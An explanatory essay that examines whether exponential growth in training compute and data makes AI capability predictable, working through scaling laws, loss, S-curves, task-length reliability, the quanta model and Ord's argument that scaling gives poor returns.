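# Does Exponential Growth in Compute and Data Make AI Progress Predictable?

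## What the claim says and the terms needed to test it

AI systems like those behind today's chatbots are produced by a training run, in which a program adjusts a model step by step to fit a very large collection of text and other data. For over a decade, developers have multiplied the computing power and data used in the largest runs, and the resulting systems have become much more capable. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) attributes much of the recent improvement to building bigger versions of existing systems, although for most of the field's history many researchers expected to need a long series of scientific breakthroughs.

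Many people use this history to forecast AI capability. They argue that the inputs to AI grow exponentially (by the same factor in each equal period, such as fivefold every year) and capability depends on those inputs, so extending the curve predicts capability. In *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, Lagerkvist (2023) described a cruder version that he considered common, in which general AI is just around the corner because scientific progress is exponential and a popular chatbot is approaching human level on certain tasks. He objected that progress comes in surges, which makes it non-linear but not necessarily exponential.

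The heads of two competing AI companies make more careful versions of the claim, which seem to disagree. Sam Altman of OpenAI writes in Altman (2025), *Three Observations*, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it, and that spending more brings "continuous and predictable gains". Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that scaling laws "predict an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Both appeal to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or compute. In Altman's version, multiplying resources by ten adds a fixed amount of intelligence, whereas in Amodei's, read literally, adding a fixed amount of computing power multiplies capability. Amodei may well mean growth over time, and "intelligence" and "capability"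 may refer to different quantities, so the two versions may not contradict each other. But calling progress "predictable" means little without specifying the quantity being predicted.

According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic compared talk of an AI slowdown in 2025 with the first weeks of Covid-19, when anyone could extrapolate the case counts but most commentators did not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs Extrapolators* calls the habit of underestimating AI "exponential blindness". Epidemiologists know that cases multiply because each infected person infects others, but nobody has an equally good explanation of why more compute produces more ability, which weakens the analogy.

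### Three questions inside the claim

Someone could accept every step of the inference or reject just one, because it bundles together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether the inputs will keep growing depends on money, chips, electricity and the supply of usable data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the past growth of training compute at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth of Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year. Investors could stop funding this growth even if additional compute kept improving models as much as before.

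Researchers can test how much output a given input produces by training models of different sizes and measuring the results. Scaling laws summarise those experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe these laws as empirical regularities that have no mathematical guarantee and may break down at levels of compute or data beyond current experience.

*Does that output amount to a useful ability?* A model can improve on a technical measure without becoming correspondingly more useful. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although its technical improvements were in line with scaling laws. Its value apparently did not grow in proportion to its input and technical output, though one commercial decision is weak evidence of this. Bengio and colleagues also point out that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems)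 may still be unable to build functional software.

Altman is very optimistic about usefulness. In his essay, he claims that the economic and social value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning that it grows faster than exponentially. He gives no argument for this, but it matters a great deal to his conclusion because it is his reason for expecting investment to continue.

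### Training, inputs and loss

A language model is a long chain of simple calculations that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into a prediction of what comes next. The prediction depends on the model's *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the others. Today's largest models have many billions of them. During *pre-training*, which takes weeks or months, a program gives the model a passage, compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers then post-train the model, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

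*Data* means the examples used in training. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) counts them. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, used to train or run a system. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compares compute to a training budget in its textbook, because a developer with more of it can train for longer, use more powerful hardware, or both. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

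Running a model also takes compute, and this use of compute has become more important. "Reasoning systems" write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the same model can give a better answer if it uses more compute. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from compute used to run models, whereas earlier ones came largely from pre-training bigger models with more data and compute. A forecaster who extends only the curve for pre-training compute therefore leaves out part of the input.

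Researchers measure how well pre-training has worked by the *loss*, the model's average error in predicting text held back from training. The error on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.61. The average cannot fall to zero, because no person or machine could always know the next word. The part that more compute, data or parameters can remove is called the *reducible loss*. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that the remainder is hard to estimate in advance.

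*Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less compute. GPT-5, for example, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but outperforms it on a range of benchmarks. Researchers combine hardware and methods in a single measure called *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a company uses four times as much compute as before, and its new methods need only half as much for the same result, its effective compute has risen eightfold.

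### Five kinds of curve

People often say "exponential" when they mean "fast". The table compares an exponential with four other relations, all of which start at 2.

| x | Linear: 2x | Exponential: 2ˣ | Power law: 2√x | Logarithmic: 2 + log₂x | Logistic: ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
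| 8 | 16 | 256 | 5.7 | 5 | 72 |
| 16 | 32 | 65,536 | 8 | 6 | 99.9 |

Each time x increases by one, the value in the linear column rises by 2 and the value in the exponential column doubles. For the power law and the logarithm, doubling x is the more natural comparison. It multiplies the power law's value by about 1.41 and adds 1 to the logarithm's. The logistic curve, or S-curve, follows the formula 100/(1 + 49 × 2¹⁻ˣ). It nearly doubles with each early step, is steepest at half its ceiling (between x = 6 and x = 7) and then levels off.

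In the first four rows, the exponential and logistic columns are close together, and so are the power law and logarithm columns. Because real measurements are noisy, someone with only those rows would struggle to tell which relation had produced them. But by x = 16, the exponential is more than 600 times the logistic.

A power law can also decrease. In scaling laws for loss, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by the same fraction, so the loss falls by a smaller amount each time.

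It also matters what x stands for. Compute has grown exponentially over time, whereas a scaling law relates loss to compute and doesn't include time. Using a scaling law to forecast a particular year therefore requires an assumption about how much compute developers will use by then.

Most charts of AI inputs have a log scale, an axis on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications, and on such an axis exponential growth is a straight line. Suppose a quantity starts at A and grows by a factor g each year. After t years it is

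y = A × gᵗ

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log A + t × log g

This is the equation of a straight line in t, with slope log g. With fivefold growth, the quantity goes 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, while its base-10 logarithm goes 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 2.8. The step from 1 to 5 adds 4 and the step from 125 to 625 adds 500, but both are the same length on a logarithmic axis.

A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, while a logarithmic relation appears as one when only the input axis is logarithmic. A reader who sees a straight line on a chart about AI therefore needs to check the scale of both axes before interpreting it.

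### What exactly is predictable

Even if the inputs grow on schedule and a scaling law holds, a forecaster may be able to predict a model's average score but not when it will gain a particular ability. For example, if a model is tested on a hundred tasks and each doubling of compute lets it pass exactly one more, its average score rises by one percentage point per doubling. Its score on a task it has yet to pass stays at 0% until one doubling raises it to 100%, and the forecaster cannot work out from the average which doubling that will be.

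Something like this happened with GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Yet loss fell smoothly with scale. They explain that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while the whole changes slowly, much as daily weather is harder to predict than seasonal averages. These models are old now, and researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, but the distinction between overall loss and performance on a single task doesn't depend on who is right.

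Amodei has written elsewhere of a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's cognitive capabilities. Lockwood, in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, comments that scaling is jagged at the micro level and smooth at the macro level, and that this view reinterprets scaling laws much as people reinterpreted Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power on chips) so that it would still hold. The worry is fair, because people can always find a smooth curve if they may choose a new measure whenever the old one stops rising.

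A forecaster can also be right about the direction and badly wrong about the date. Suppose some measured capability has to grow a thousandfold, about ten doublings, before AI can do a certain job. This takes three years and four months if the capability doubles every four months, but almost six years if it doubles every seven. A government or a worker planning for the change would do very different things depending on which doubling time was right.

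People who expect the growth to stop face the same problem. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (S-curves). Alexander agrees that no process can grow forever, but argues that this doesn't tell anyone when growth will slow. He says the best guide is an understanding of what drives the trend. When that is missing, he proposes assuming that the trend will last about as long as it already has, a rule of thumb known as Lindy's law. Dating the era of scaling from 2019, he gets roughly seven more years, with a 22% chance of less than two. The same rule gives a one-in-four chance that the trend runs past 2047, so it doesn't closely predict when the trend will end. Bengio and colleagues reach a similarly wide range by a different method. They write that most experts expect further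 improvement, but they treat four scenarios for 2030 as plausible, from a complete stall to rapid acceleration.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim. One can work out mathematically what follows from an assumed relation between input and output, but not which relation holds. Training experiments can help identify the relation, because researchers choose the compute and data and measure the result, but they reach only as far as somebody has paid to train. The historical record includes the largest systems ever built, but compute, data, methods and spending all changed together, so it is hard to credit any one of them. Psychological experiments test whether people can extend a curve by eye (they tend to underestimate exponential growth), so they are evidence about forecasters rather than about what AI will do. Past forecasts give a track record, though a short one. Erdil (2025), in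 *What AI can currently do is not the story*, separates two common methods of forecasting. One extrapolates from past capabilities, and the other reasons from first principles about such things as the resources the human brain uses, the training data available in each domain and the cost of getting reward signals on different tasks. The claim is an extrapolation, but first-principles reasoning still matters because it could give a reason for the curve to bend at a particular point.

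## How one exponential input produces outputs of different shapes

Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs grows exactly fivefold every year, which is close to its past pace. If C₀ is the compute in the starting year, then after t years

C = C₀ × 5ᵗ

ln C = ln C₀ + 1.61 × t

because the natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. What happens to the output depends on how it relates to C, and three relations that researchers often use give three very different curves.

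### A loss that falls by a fixed percentage

Assume that the reducible loss, R, follows a power law in compute, with a constant k and an exponent a:

R = k × C⁻ᵃ

Substituting the growth of compute gives R = R₀ × 5⁻ᵃᵗ, so the reducible loss falls by the same percentage each year. That percentage is 7.7% if a is 0.05 and 21% if a is 0.15.

To halve the reducible loss, developers have to multiply compute by 2 to the power 1/a, where a is the scaling exponent. With an exponent of 0.05 this is 2²⁰, or about a million, which takes 8.6 years if compute grows fivefold a year. With an exponent of 0.15 it is about a hundred, which takes 2.9 years. These exponents are illustrative, and researchers have to measure the real ones by training models. The measurement matters because tripling the exponent, as in this example, cuts the required increase in compute by a factor of about ten thousand.

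If the reducible loss starts at 1 and the exponent is 0.05, the first year removes 0.077 and the tenth year removes 0.037. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage than the reducible part does. If the irreducible part is 1.5, the total starts at 2.5. A million times the compute then halves the reducible part but lowers the total only to 2.0, a fall of 20%.

### A test score that follows an S-curve

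A test score can't rise forever, because nobody can get more than 100% of the questions right. Forecasters therefore often work with the *odds*, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The natural logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, has no ceiling, so it can rise in step with the logarithm of compute:

ln (s / (1 − s)) = A + b × ln C

Here s is the score as a fraction, and A and b are constants. Since ln C rises by 1.61 a year, the log-odds rise by 1.61 × b. If b = 0.87, they rise by 1.4 a year. A score of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, which rise to −1.54, −0.14, 1.26, 2.66 and 4.06 over the next five years. Converting back with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) gives scores of about 18%, 46%, 78%, 93% and 98%.

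The yearly gains are 13, 28, 32, 15 and 5 percentage points. In the two years before the score reached 5%, it rose from 0.3% to 1.3% to 5%, which few people would have noticed. The score then appeared to surge and slow down, although compute grew by the same factor every year and the log-odds rose by the same amount. The late slowdown is poor evidence that AI progress has slowed, because the system has few questions left to get right.

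The middle of the curve is almost straight. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* describes the same pattern in real benchmarks, where scores plotted against the logarithm of compute form a kind of S-curve, but most of the gains happen in a nearly linear stretch. This is why people often summarise such results as logarithmic returns. But the odds on the imaginary test grow exponentially, multiplying by about four each year.

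### A quantity that grows exponentially

For a third kind of output, Q, assume that its own logarithm rises in step with the logarithm of compute:

ln Q = B + m × ln C

Taking exponentials of both sides gives Q = Q₀ × 5ᵐᵗ, so Q grows exponentially with time. If m is 1, Q grows fivefold a year, as compute does. If m is 0.5, Q grows 2.24-fold a year and doubles roughly every ten months.

The reciprocal of the reducible loss also follows a power law, but with a positive exponent, so it grows exponentially as the loss falls. With a = 0.05, it grows very slowly, by 8.4% a year, and doubles every 8.6 years.

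| Year | Compute | Reducible loss (a = 0.05) | Test score | Q (m = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 5% | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.92 | 18% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.85 | 46% | 5 |
| 3 | 125 | 0.79 | 78% | 11 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.72 | 93% | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 0.67 | 98% | 56 |

Each output depends on time only through ln C, so slower compute growth would slow them all by the same factor without stopping any of them. If compute doubled each year, each change would take 2.3 times as long. Halving the reducible loss would take 20 years, the test score would take more than nine years to rise from 5% to 93%, and Q would double every two years.

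### How small gains in reliability lengthen tasks

The length of task that a system can finish is a good candidate for Q. Suppose a task has n steps, the system gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and any mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the length that the system finishes half the time:

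n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A system that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% length of 69 steps. At 99.5% the length is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693, so an improvement of 0.9 percentage points makes the length ten times greater. When errors are rare, the formula is close to 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short questions can make progress look slower than it is. The paper calculates how accurate a system must be on a single step for the 50% length to double every period. For lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, the required accuracy is about 50%, 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gains in accuracy shrink from 21 points to 2, which looks like stagnation on a short test, even though the length keeps doubling. The paper adds that employers often pay people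 for their time, so the length of the tasks a system can complete may reflect its economic value better than its accuracy on a single question.

The argument is mathematically correct, but its formula doesn't include time. Length grows exponentially over time only if the error rate falls exponentially over time, which the formula doesn't establish. Length also doubles in the time it takes the error rate to halve, so it grows no faster than the error falls. If the error per step fell like the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.15, the error would halve and the length would double every 2.9 years.

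Sinha and colleagues cite a finding from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the length of tasks AI systems could complete had been doubling every seven months. If compute, growing fivefold a year, were the only cause, the error per step would have to fall with an exponent of about 0.74, far steeper than either of the illustrative exponents for loss. Either errors on practical steps respond to compute much more strongly than text prediction does, or much of the growth in task length comes from something else, such as better methods.

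Growth can also run into a ceiling. If one step in a thousand fails for a reason no model can fix, such as ambiguous instructions, the 50% length can't exceed 693 steps however much compute developers use.

### Whether the steps are independent

Sinha and colleagues then tested the assumption behind the formula. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the facts and the plan, so any failure would have to come from carrying out the plan.

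The researchers first tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out intermediate steps. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. But even the best, the largest Qwen3 model, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy on each turn had stayed at 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not visibly decline. The researchers did not fit a scaling law to these results because neither family had more than four sizes.

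Accuracy could have fallen during the task because models get worse as the text they have to keep track of grows longer, or because a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. With more wrong answers in the record, accuracy dropped further, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. It may occur because a model trained to continue text in the most likely way follows a record full of errors with more errors.

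So for these models the steps were not independent, and the simple formula was too optimistic. The Qwen3 reasoning models, by contrast, had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers didn't establish why. They suggest that training on task success may weaken the models' tendency to continue the text, or that the models may be less influenced by earlier turns because the system deletes their earlier reasoning.

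Another experiment measured the largest number of additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered directly managed no more than six. If we assume the steps are independent, GPT-5's result corresponds to a per-step accuracy of about 99.99% and Claude 4 Sonnet's to about 99.95%. No ordinary test would distinguish these accuracies, yet GPT-5 could do five times as many steps. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

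The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for completing long real-world tasks. They also reviewed annotated failures from three tests for agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions by themselves. They estimate that failures resembling self-conditioning made up roughly 20% of the total on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, but acknowledge that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective.

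Evidence from practical tasks suggests that the assumption fails in the opposite direction. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a model that uses the same formula with minutes instead of steps, so the risk of failure is constant for each minute a person would need for the task. He wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that a later essay by Gus Hamilton had shown fairly convincingly that the risk falls as a task goes on.

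This can happen even if no system improves during any task. Suppose half of all tasks have a 5% risk of failure at each step and the other half have a 0.1% risk. The average risk on the first step is 2.6%. After 50 steps, the system has failed most of the hard tasks, so the remaining attempts are mostly at easy tasks and the average risk per step is about 0.5%.

Whether the risk of failure stays constant or falls during a task matters a lot to anyone who needs reliability. If the risk is constant, a system that completes 70-minute tasks half the time would complete one-minute tasks 99% of the time. If the risk falls, more failures happen early, and the length that the system completes 99% of the time is shorter. Ord reports that Hamilton's estimates of the 99% length differ from METR's by a factor of 20, and that the data aren't sufficient to show which are right. A trend in the 50% length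 is therefore a poor guide to when an employer could depend on a system.

The formula also assumes that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. A system that makes an error on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine in ten of those errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%. This raises the length of task it can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. Better error-checking can therefore have the same effect as a tenfold improvement in accuracy, at least where mistakes are easy to undo. But Sinha and colleagues got mixed results when they prompted models to check their earlier answers, because the checking used up space in the context window and introduced new errors.

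### Many abrupt skills and one smooth average

Multi-step tasks can turn slow improvement into rapid growth. Many sudden improvements can also add up to a slow, smooth curve. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that this is how the power law for loss arises.

They assume that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and facts, which they call *quanta*. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Training picks up the most useful ones first, and usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th most useful quantum matters for a share of predictions proportional to

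1 / k^(a + 1)

A model that has learned the first n quanta still does badly on predictions that need the others. The shares from quantum n + 1 onwards add up to a total roughly proportional to n⁻ᵃ, so the reducible loss is a power law in the number of quanta learned. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the reducible loss is also a power law in model size, with the same exponent. For data, the assumption is that a model learns a quantum only after training on enough examples of it, so learning rare quanta requires very large collections of text.

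On this account, doubling a model's parameters doubles the number of skills it has. But with an exponent of 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured in one family of language models, it lowers the reducible loss by only 5.6%, because the new skills are rarely needed to predict text. If developers increased parameters exponentially, the number of skills would grow exponentially while the loss fell slowly. Whether this is a lot of progress depends on how much people value rare skills. A skill that rarely helps predict the next word on the internet could still be very valuable, as specialised medical knowledge is.

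To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem out of 500 small puzzles, some of which appeared much more often than others. In each puzzle, a network had to determine whether a particular set of three digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on any one puzzle stayed flat, then dropped suddenly once the network or its training data was large enough. The drops came at different sizes for different puzzles, and the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly, close to the predicted power law.

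The evidence from real language models is weaker. The researchers examined models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters on about ten million pieces of text. For some words the loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several. They can explain this if most predictions rely on many quanta, though they concede that a simpler explanation might be that learning is gradual at every level. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces. They also sorted 10,000 predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill. The sizes of the groups fell off with a slope of −1.24, while the theory implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is only rough.

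According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how fast loss falls as training continues. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends it to the case where developers run short of new text. Repeating text doesn't add examples of new rare skills, so the supply of distinct data limits how many skills a language model can learn, and extra parameters help less. Fivefold growth in compute would then no longer produce skills at the old rate.

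The quanta model would explain jumps like GPT-3's in three-digit addition. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting such jumps by estimating how often a skill would help predict the training text, and from that, when a model would learn it relative to other skills. Such forecasts seem difficult for the abilities people care most about, such as running a company or designing an experiment, because they probably combine a huge number of skills.

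### Ord's argument that scaling gives poor returns

People can accept the mathematics of scaling laws and still disagree about whether the returns are good. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord argues that the scaling laws that impressed the AI industry are evidence of very poor returns. He starts from a chart in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, in which halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. If accuracy means the reciprocal of the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of the accuracy, the data as the 11th power, and the number of parameters as the 13th.

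Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, and in practice the power is rarely above 3. Ord thinks a power of 20 would not normally count as tractable. He thinks the situation is worse where accuracy rises only with the logarithm of compute, as on the mathematics problems in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, because this is the pattern expected from brute force. He also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most areas of life, people who put in 70 times the resources would expect a visible improvement, and would worry if each further improvement required another 70-fold increase.

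The returns look this poor partly because Ord measures them in loss, which is already a logarithm. A loss of 6 means the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20. Measured by that probability, the same millionfold increase in compute brought a twentyfold improvement instead of a twofold one. Returns still diminish steeply by this measure, so the choice of unit affects Ord's number more than his conclusion.

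Ord considers the objection that better methods also help. He cites Epoch AI's estimates that compute had grown fourfold a year and that better methods had cut the compute needed by two thirds each year, so effective compute had grown twelvefold a year. He answers that better methods change only the constant in the formula, which leaves the curve of accuracy against compute as unfavourable as before. I think he is right about the curve but understates how much better methods affect a forecast of dates.

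If compute alone grew fourfold a year, halving the loss at an exponent of 0.05 would take ten years. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, it takes 5.6 years.

Another reply is that returns like these are common in technology. In many industries, the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles, a regularity known as Wright's law. Each further saving therefore takes exponentially more production, yet few people conclude that solar panels or batteries have failed. The comparison is fair in form, because Wright's law is also a power law, but the exponents can differ greatly. If each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%, costs halve after about a ninefold increase in production, whereas halving the loss on OpenAI's chart takes a millionfold increase in compute.

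The most important reply to Ord, which he largely grants in the essay, is that a model's value may not track its loss. Financial returns could rise much faster than technical quality, and a company might build something enormously valuable, such as a system that can do most human work, before it runs out of money. Ord concludes that progress over time has been impressive even though progress per unit of resources has not, and that the scaling laws describe "poor but predictable scaling".

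It is unclear whether value grows fast enough to pay for the compute. In the discussion with Tremlett and Ord, Ben West raised an argument from OpenAI, whose charts showed compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. West noted that if a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, it can't justify more than twice the cost, but he thought this assumption was too simple. He asked whether anyone had evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities.

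Ord didn't have such evidence, but he doubted that the charts provided it. If compute caused the revenue, revenue would have to be almost exactly proportional to compute, with an exponent of 1.0, compared with 0.05 for loss. That relationship would also have to hold while competitors, customers and training methods all changed. He thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. Two curves that match over a few years don't show which explanation is right, so the link from compute to value remains the least tested part of the case for scaling.

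Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to Ord's related essays on the cost of running models. It estimates that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and suggests that reinforcement learning may give better returns than Ord estimates. It also warns that the fall in cost may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small, cheap models. Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, since the best result available can become more expensive each year while last year's best result becomes much cheaper.

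### Why the unit has to come first

The disagreement between Altman and Amodei now looks much smaller. If intelligence is the logarithm of resources, as Altman writes, fivefold annual growth in resources raises it by the same amount each year. If we instead measure capability as the exponential of Altman's quantity, it grows fivefold a year, which is closer to how Amodei talks. The two measures rank every system in the same order and fit the same training runs equally well.

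The claim that "capability grows exponentially" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the unit in which capability is measured. Using the table above, one person could cite the loss and call progress slow, another could cite the test score and call it nearly finished, and a third could cite Q and call it exponential. Measuring those systems further wouldn't settle the argument, because all three people already agree on the measurements.

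Some units are still more useful than others. Log-odds are convenient for fitting curves, but employers have no use for them. People can plan around the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, or the cost of a finished piece of work, because these measures have a meaning outside the formula. A claim such as "the length of software task that the best system completes half the time doubles every seven months" specifies a quantity, a success rate and a growth rate, so it can be proved wrong.

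## Training experiments: how prediction error falls with compute and data

The returns to extra compute depend heavily on whether the scaling exponent is closer to 0.05 or 0.15. Researchers estimate the exponent by training models, and nearly all of them use the same experimental design. They fix an architecture, a body of text and rules for training, then train many small models that differ only in parameter count and the amount of text they process. They record each model's loss on held-out text, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the loss of a larger model. Then they train the larger model and compare its loss with the prediction. This comparison is the real test, because a curve with several adjustable constants can fit the small models closely and still mispredict the loss of larger ones.

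Researchers count text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text.

### Kaplan's power laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, including Amodei, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Ord used a chart from this OpenAI paper to argue that scaling gives poor returns.

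"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that loss followed a power law in parameters, data and compute when the other inputs weren't limiting performance. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute, optimally allocated, lowered it by about 11%. The trend held up to the largest models tested.

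These exponents describe the whole loss, not just its reducible part, because the formulas have no floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew the trend had to level off and estimated where. Their recipe increases data so slowly with compute that a loss limited by data could fall only in proportion to C^(−0.03), while their main trend falls in proportion to C^(−0.05). The two curves cross at roughly 9 × 10²³ operations and a loss of about 1.7, so the main trend has to fail by then. They warned that the crossing point could be ten times higher or lower. Today's largest runs use over a hundred times as much compute, so developers have long since passed the point where the original law had to break. They did so partly by increasing data faster than the recipe called for.

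That advice was to spend most extra compute on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. The advice favored size even though data has the larger exponent, because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Developers put their extra compute mainly into size. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than two per parameter.

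### Chinchilla and the loss formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to the very different conclusion that, as compute increases, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods that all implied this result. In one method, they fixed the compute and varied the model's size. Small models lacked capacity and large ones saw too little text, so the loss was lowest at a size in between.

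Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model, so any loss they measured partway through a long run was higher than a run planned to stop there would have reached, because the learning rate was still high. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also used larger models, most of them above 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

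*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) identifies another cause, which is that Kaplan's team left embedding parameters out of its count. These parameters represent the vocabulary and make up a large share of a small model. The paper used Hoffmann's formula to generate artificial results for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, counted the parameters Kaplan's way, and got a coefficient close to Kaplan's 0.73. Two teams can apparently both fit the same underlying relation well and still give developers very different advice.

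Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and was trained on over four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). It predicted text better than Gopher on all 19 parts of a standard collection and did better on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. Model size and the amount of text may not explain all of the improvement, because Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and a slightly different data mixture. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only two large runs to compare.

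Their formula for the loss is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, and N and D are again parameters and tokens. E is the irreducible part of the loss. A / N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B / D^β is the extra loss from too little text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

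For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Ten times more of both, which takes a hundred times the compute, gives

L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81

The reducible loss halves, from about 0.25 to 0.12, so its exponent in compute is close to 0.15. The total loss falls by only 6%.

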